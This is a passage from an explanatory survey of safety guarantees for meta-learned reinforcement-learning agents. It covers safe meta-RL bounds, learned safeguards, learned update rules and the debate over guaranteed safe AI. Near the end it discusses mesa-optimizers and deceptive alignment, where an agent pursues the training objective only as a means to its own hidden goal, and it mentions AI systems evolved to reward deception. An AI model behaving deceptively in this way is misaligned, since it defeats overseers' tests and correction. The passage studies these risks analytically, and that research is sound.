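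Suppose γ = 0.9 and the safe policy has a margin of 0.5. The worst possible candidate has a constraint value of −10, so a mixture is certain to be safe only while α is at most 0.048. Apart from a small allowance for training error, the algorithm starts at half of that, 0.024. Each successful comparison narrows the range in which the candidate's true value can lie, which allows a larger α. If the training errors are negligible, α passes one half at the eleventh increase and 0.99 at the twenty-second. (The formula for these increases appears to have lost a factor of ε in print. Without it, α would fall.)

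The guarantee applies to the average over episodes, including the random choice of policy. When the program runs a candidate, that candidate controls the whole episode. With α = 0.024, a dangerous candidate would control about one episode in 40 until the program discarded it. A shield like the one from Feng and colleagues would still check each of the candidate's actions.

### How many samples safety takes

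Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs is safe and the final one is near-optimal after a number of samples of order

C/(ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁵)

Here ε is the shortfall in reward that the user accepts, and logarithmic factors are left out. The covering number C is the smallest number of tasks whose neighbourhoods, with radius proportional to ξε, contain nearly all of the distribution. Without meta-training, the best comparable method that learns a model of the environment needs a number of order S²A/(ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁶), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Meta-training therefore helps most when the tasks vary in few ways. If d independent quantities vary uniformly between tasks, C grows like (1/ε)ᵈ and the advantage disappears.

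A lower bound shows that, for some task distributions, every algorithm needs this many samples, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds even for algorithms that may explore unsafely, as long as their final policy is safe. On the hardest distributions, exploring safely therefore increases the number of samples needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

The constants in the theorem are much less favourable. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C, where the user chooses δ. With C = 100 and δ = 0.01, the probability is only 33%. Setting δ = 0.001 raises it to 93%, but training then starts by sampling about 48 million tasks. For the margin of 0.5 and a million planned episodes, the agent would run only the safe policy for about 280,000 episodes before first raising α.

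The experiment was much smaller than one would expect from these numbers. The agent moves on a 7 × 7 grid towards a goal and should avoid red cells, and the tasks differ only in how often a move goes in a random direction. At low noise the best route is a shortcut between the red cells, and at high noise it is a detour along the edge. Ni and Kamgarpour computed the safe policy by solving the noisiest task exactly, since any policy that is safe there is safe on the others. On ten test tasks, their algorithm and three earlier methods all kept the expected cost within the limit, and theirs lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of the others.

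That limit still allows some dangerous runs. Each visit to a red cell costs 10, discounted by 0.9 per step, and the expected total must be at most 1.5. Entering a red cell once, five steps into a run, costs about 5.9, so a policy that did this in a quarter of its runs would stay within the limit.

### Average violations over a sequence of tasks

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study whether an agent that faces a sequence of tasks can use each one to make the next easier. (A CMDP is a constrained Markov decision process, the formal name for a constrained decision problem.) Within each task, the agent runs M steps of an existing algorithm, CRPO. At each step, CRPO adjusts the policy towards lower cost if it exceeds a cost limit, and towards higher reward otherwise. Checking the limit acts as the test and the cost-reducing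 step as the fallback, although CRPO applies the fallback only after the policy has exceeded the limit.

After each task, the meta-learner adjusts the starting policy and the learning rate for the next one. CRPO's error bound is small when the starting policy is close to the optimal one, so the meta-learner moves the starting policy closer to the policies that earlier tasks produced. After T tasks, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation of each constraint are both at most a constant times

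(1/√M) · √(1/√T + E + D²)

E is the average error from using learned policies in place of the unknown optimal ones, and D measures how far the tasks' policies lie from the best single starting policy. If the tasks are nearly identical, D is close to zero and experience keeps helping. If they differ, the bound levels off at about D/√M, even when E is negligible. Another version adapts the learning rate and allows the best starting policy to change over time.

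These are bounds on averages, so a negative violation can offset a positive one. If 99 tasks end 0.05 below the limit and one ends 4.95 above it, the average violation is zero. They also cover only the policy that CRPO returns for each task, so the policies it tries on the way can be worse.

The tasks in this problem class share the same states and actions, and the starting policy must give every action in every state a fixed minimum probability above zero, because CRPO's bound becomes infinite otherwise. If that minimum is 0.01, an agent that passes through 50 states that each have one disastrous action has at least a 39% chance of taking one of those actions. A fully safe starting policy like Ni and Kamgarpour's might violate this requirement by never choosing such an action.

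Khattar and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes, and on a simulated two-link pendulum, running robot and humanoid. On Frozen Lake, the method reached higher rewards and lower violations sooner than agents that started from random policies or from an average of earlier ones. On the pendulum, it ended with no violations, while an agent that started from another task's policy earned a high reward but broke both constraints. Khattar and colleagues list methods with zero violations as future work.

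### Learned safeguards without a proof

In an earlier approach, the safeguard itself comes from training. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, give an agent two networks. The policy network learns during the agent's lifetime. The "instinct" network changes only between generations, through an evolutionary algorithm that mutates its weights and keeps the agents that do best. For each component of an action, the instinct network outputs a substitute value and a number s between 0 and 1. The agent then carries out

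s × (policy's action) + (1 − s) × (substitute action)

If the policy proposes a move of 0.1 towards a hazard and the instinct network outputs s = 0.2 and a substitute action of −0.1, the agent moves 0.06 away from the hazard. Here s serves as the test and the substitute action as the fallback.

Grbic and Risi used a two-dimensional navigation task with four hazardous areas. The agent must find one of four hidden goals using only its reward, and loses 10 points for every step in a hazard. During evolution it practises each goal for 2,000 steps, and its penalties reduce its chance of being selected. They report that the evolved agents learned to reach new goals without entering the hazardous areas, and outperformed meta-trained networks without an instinct.

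The task family is the closest thing to a problem class here, and its hazards are assumed to be the same in every task. Near a hazard that did not appear during evolution, s may not fall to zero, and as long as s is above zero, a strong enough action by the policy network can still contribute to a collision. The design resembles a shield whose condition is learned rather than proved, so the only evidence of its safety comes from testing.

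In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024), a person writes the safety rule and the agent has to learn to follow it. The safeguard is a finite-state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur, so the rule can depend on what happened earlier. In the paper's Minecraft-like grid, lava is forbidden until the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench, where it could build a bridge. The safeguard penalizes the agent for breaking the rule but does not block the action. Agents trained this way broke the rules less often than the baselines did, but they could still break them while learning.

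## Whether such guarantees could bound a meta-learned agent

Researchers designed the learning rules of most of the agents described so far. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes learning these rules too. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would start from simple ingredients and produce general AI, meaning AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. Its three pillars are searching automatically for network architectures, meta-learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which agents train. The alternative, which Clune calls the manual path, is for researchers to discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then combine them.

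Clune gives two main reasons to expect the automatic route to work. Learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, for example in computer vision. And Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced the human mind, though it needed an enormous amount of computation. He thought this route was more likely to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

He also considers it the more dangerous route. Researchers would have less control over the system's values than if they built it piece by piece, and competitive environments could reward deception or violence. The result would probably be a large black box. It could also arrive suddenly, because the same amount of computation might achieve far more once someone added the last missing ingredient.

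Clune calls for safety research specific to AI-GAs but does not propose a mathematical bound on the learner. A bound would be valuable because an AI-GA produces an agent that keeps learning, and tests before release show only how the agent behaves before it has learned anything new. Like Safe-L2O's theorem, the bound would have to hold whatever the learned part did.

Prémont-Schwarz, Vítků and colleagues call the mechanisms of Loss-Guarded L2O "completely general" and expect them to help more complex meta-learning systems, but they leave testing this to future work. The claim is plausible for the guard's comparison, which needs only two candidates and a score for each. The guarantee also needs a quantity that the guard can measure before committing to a step, a trusted fallback, a way to undo a trial, and a stated class of problems.

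### Learning in the weights and learning in the activations

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as a map

f(θ, ξ, D) = Δθ

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, ξ for any extra quantities that the rule maintains, and D for the agent's experience. A rule of this form produces an explicit change Δθ, which a program can examine before adding it to θ.

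Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) discovered the learning rule DiscoRL by meta-training. An agent that uses DiscoRL outputs a policy and additional predictions that have no predefined meaning. A neural network called the meta-network uses these outputs and the rewards to define a loss function, and the agent changes its weights to reduce that loss. During discovery, many agents learned in different environments with the same meta-network, and the program adjusted the meta-network to improve their performance. The resulting rules matched or outperformed the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks and worked in environments not used in meta-training.

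*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes a case small enough to inspect by eye. Two players repeatedly choose between two actions, and the agent's policy is one probability for each of five states. After each match, a frozen meta-network changes the weights of a small network that sets these probabilities. A guard could calculate how much each proposed change would shift the probabilities and reject it if the shift is too large. For example, if an action has a probability of 50%, adding 2 to its log-odds raises that to 88%.

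Other agents learn without changing their weights. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, an agent uncovers tiles on a 7 × 7 board, gaining a point for each red tile and losing one for each blue tile. At every move, an LSTM with 120 units receives the board, the previous action and its reward. The LSTM's activations, the numbers it carries from one move to the next, hold what the agent has learned about the board. The weights are fixed after training, so Δθ is zero throughout a game, but each choice can still depend on everything the agent has uncovered.

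A program could record how these activations change, but a guard would have no basis for evaluating the change, because no classical algorithm supplies alternative activations for comparison and no loss is attached to them. The guard can reliably interpret only the agent's next proposed action, so it has to check that action instead, as a shield does.

Some networks fall between these two kinds. Clune describes networks in which each connection has a fixed part, set by outer training, and a part that changes with the network's activity during the agent's life. Because these weight changes are part of the network's ordinary operation, the program would have to interrupt the agent continually to test them.

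### Measuring a step before taking it

A loss guard for DiscoRL would copy the agent, update one copy with the discovered rule and the other with a hand-designed rule, and keep whichever copy earned more reward. The guard could not compare the copies using the meta-network's loss, because that loss is part of the learned rule and a lower value does not necessarily mean more reward.

When the optimizee is an image classifier, the guard can measure its loss on stored photographs without affecting anything else. A new policy earns reward only by acting, so outside a simulator the guard would have to run it in the real world to determine whether to reject it.

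In a simulator the test does no harm, but it can require a lot of data. If one policy succeeds in 90% of episodes and another in 91%, the program has to run each for about 15,000 episodes before the difference reaches three standard errors. Reusing recorded episodes avoids running new ones, but the old policy chose the actions in those recordings. The standard correction weights each episode by how many times more likely its actions are under the new policy than under the old one. If the new policy makes each of an episode's 50 actions 10% more likely, the episode's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

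Even with exact measurements, the guarantee would be weaker than in the convex case, because without convexity the loss guard leads only towards points where the gradient is zero. Suppose an agent chooses the better of two actions with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and that action earns d more reward than the other. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p)d. At p = 0.001 this is about 0.001d, so the gradient is nearly zero even though the policy picks the worse action 99.9% of the time.

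A guard that compares payoffs after only one match can also reject good updates. An opponent-shaping rule is meant to influence how the other player learns, so a good update may lower the payoff in the next match. Similarly, a guard that compares losses after every step rejects the long steps in a good schedule.

Restricting the update formula avoids some of these measurements. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* confines the search to Mirror Learning, a family of algorithms that includes the widely used hand-designed method PPO. Meta-training sets only the "drift" function, which penalizes moving away from the current policy. Exact Mirror Learning updates provably never lower the expected reward, but neural networks trained on sampled episodes only approximate those updates.

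### Fallbacks and undoing a trial

Gradient descent is a good fallback for a convex problem because its convergence proof holds from any starting point. An agent's fallback policy usually works only from some states. Full braking, for example, keeps a train safe only if there is enough track left to stop. Doing nothing is not always safe, since an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a fallback for self-driving cars. Monitors check whether the car's assumptions about its surroundings still hold, and if they don't, a backup system takes over with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions. Engineers can design such a backup because people know what a car should do when something goes wrong. An agent that could take on any task would need a safe response to every kind of failure.

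Undoing a trial is easy in a simulator. Oh and colleagues made their agents, environments and meta-learning deterministic and resumable from saved states, so a program could return to an earlier point and try a different update. Outside a simulator, restoring the agent's weights does not undo the actions it has already taken.

An agent's updates are even harder to undo when other agents are learning too. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) studies an agent with a discovered rule working alongside a teammate that is also learning. Each update to the agent changes the teammate's experience, and the teammate's updates then change the agent's. Restoring the agent's old weights would not undo what the teammate had learned in the meantime.

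An agent that learns in its activations can be reset, which erases both useful and harmful learning. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, the agent's memory normally starts each episode at zero.

### The class of problems

Meta reinforcement learning often does specify its problems. *Introducing neuromodulation in deep neural networks to learn adaptive behaviours* defines a distribution over decision problems, and a new problem is drawn from it at the start of each episode. The agent learns about that problem only from the states it visits and the rewards it receives. This definition is enough for a probability bound if future tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution.

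DiscoRL's environments do not meet this condition, because people chose them and meta-training used them. Oh and colleagues used 57 Atari games for Disco57 and added two more collections for Disco103. Even if all 103 environments had been fresh random draws and Disco103 had succeeded on every one, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.9%.

A program that generates environments could supply a much larger sample. *GREMLIN* (2026) meta-trains a rule on generated games for 224.8 million steps, less than 1% of the roughly 34.2 billion it attributes to Disco57. The training program includes a teacher that adapts to the agents' performance, so the training games do not come from a fixed distribution. An engineer could freeze the generator after training and count failures on new games, but the resulting bound would apply only to games from that generator.

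Clune's preferred form of the third pillar is an open-ended search that keeps producing new kinds of challenge, so later tasks need not resemble earlier ones. This makes it hard to state any class of problems. A designer cannot simply include every environment in the class, because no policy would be safe in all of them. Suppose an agent must pull one of two levers. The left lever causes a disaster in one environment, the right lever causes one in another, and the agent cannot tell the environments apart beforehand. Any policy then has at least a 50% chance of disaster in one of them.

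### Two policies with the same training loss

Even if all four conditions held, a convergence theorem would show only that training approaches a solution of the training objective. It would not show whether the objective is right or how the agent will act in situations that training did not cover.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) covers models that training happens to turn into optimizers, rather than update rules trained to optimize other systems. Hubinger and colleagues call such models mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer searches among possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it, which can differ from the training objective. An agent that learns in its activations could be a mesa-optimizer, but only if it carries out such a search. Hubinger and colleagues warn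 that safety properties of the training process may not transfer to the optimizer it produces.

Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In training, an agent that heads for doors earns the same reward as one that heads for red things. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door, the first agent still reaches the door, while the second goes to the red object.

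A small model shows why the guarantees do not distinguish an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red objects. Suppose the agent gives each object a score of u if it is a door plus v if it is red, and heads for the object with the highest score. In training, the score of a red door should match its reward of 1, so the loss is ½(u + v − 1)². This function is convex and smooth, and it reaches its minimum of zero at every point on the line u + v = 1.

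| Weights (u, v) | Training loss | Score of a blue door | Score of a red object | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | the door |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | the red object |
| (½, ½) | 0 | ½ | ½ | either |

Gradient descent from (0, 0) with a step size of ½ reaches (½, ½) in one step. A learned optimizer could reach any of the three points, and all of them satisfy the convergence theorems. The fixed-point residual is zero at each, and the losses are equal, so a loss guard could not distinguish them. A probability bound estimated from red-door mazes would be equally good for all three. Even with the shrinking corrections of Martin and colleagues, a run could end at any point on the line, because their theorem concerns only the distance to the set of solutions.

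Also training on some blue doors would fix this example. This adds a term ½(u − 1)² to the loss, making (1, 0) the only minimum. But the designer has to think of blue doors first. If the reward is wrong, a better guard only makes training reach the wrong goal more reliably.

Tests may also miss the difference if the agent behaves well for the wrong reason. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer pursues the training objective only as a means to its own objective. They say the conditions under which mesa-optimizers arise are very poorly understood, so the example shows what could happen but not how often. The objection applies equally to agents trained with Adam. A convergence guarantee would still be useful for either kind of agent because it would rule out a learning process that diverges.

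### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Another approach is to leave the agent's objective alone and check the agent's effects. Dalrymple and colleagues call a system *guaranteed safe* if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, the specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The adaptive shield for the train is a small example that uses equations of motion as its world model and a point on the track as its specification.

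The framework does not depend on how developers produced the AI, so in principle it covers meta-learned agents too. It also partly answers the objection about objectives. A rule against approaching red objects that are not doors would stop the wrong policy in the maze, whatever objective the agent had learned. But someone still has to write that rule, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as a system's setting becomes more open-ended. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and a simpler measure of harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimizes against it.

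They also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model, first by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an agent that acts once a second with ε = 10⁻⁶, this bound falls to 37% after about 12 days. A useful long-term guarantee would therefore need an extremely accurate model or frequent new checks.

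Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate world models are possible. But the guarantee needs a model that people can trust, and an AI's ability to predict the world doesn't give them one. They also argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting bound will be tight enough to use.

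In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, because its proponents must then show that the world model matches reality. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) urges extreme scepticism about claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. A commenter on Dickson's post gives the example of a programmer who can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, a common security flaw, but who would need a model of every database server on the internet to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in one of them.

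Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies there that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. An untrusted AI would supply a design or action with a proof, which a simple trusted program would check. Better automated theorem provers would make this easier, but they would not produce the model of the database servers.

Ammann, another co-author, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as everything it implies is true. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 can support a proof without predicting the temperature. Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that useful models of this kind are not feasible and called the approach "vaporware". Another commenter thought this was unfair to a proposal less than a year old with funded projects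 under way.

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring a system while it runs, which Ammann recommends, would be pointless if a guarantee existed. That argument is weak, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can detect when the model stops fitting. A harder question from the same discussion is how to model human psychology in this way. No message can be proved safe if the model allows people to react to it in any way, but a model that rules out some reactions may be wrong.

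Omohundro's example of a DNA synthesizer avoids this difficulty. A biosafety board approves a list of sequences, and the machine makes only those. The check is a lookup before synthesis, the fallback is to do nothing, and there is no trial to undo. This works however an AI learned to choose its requests, as long as the list is sound and nobody can tamper with the machine. No comparable list exists for an agent that writes software or gives advice.
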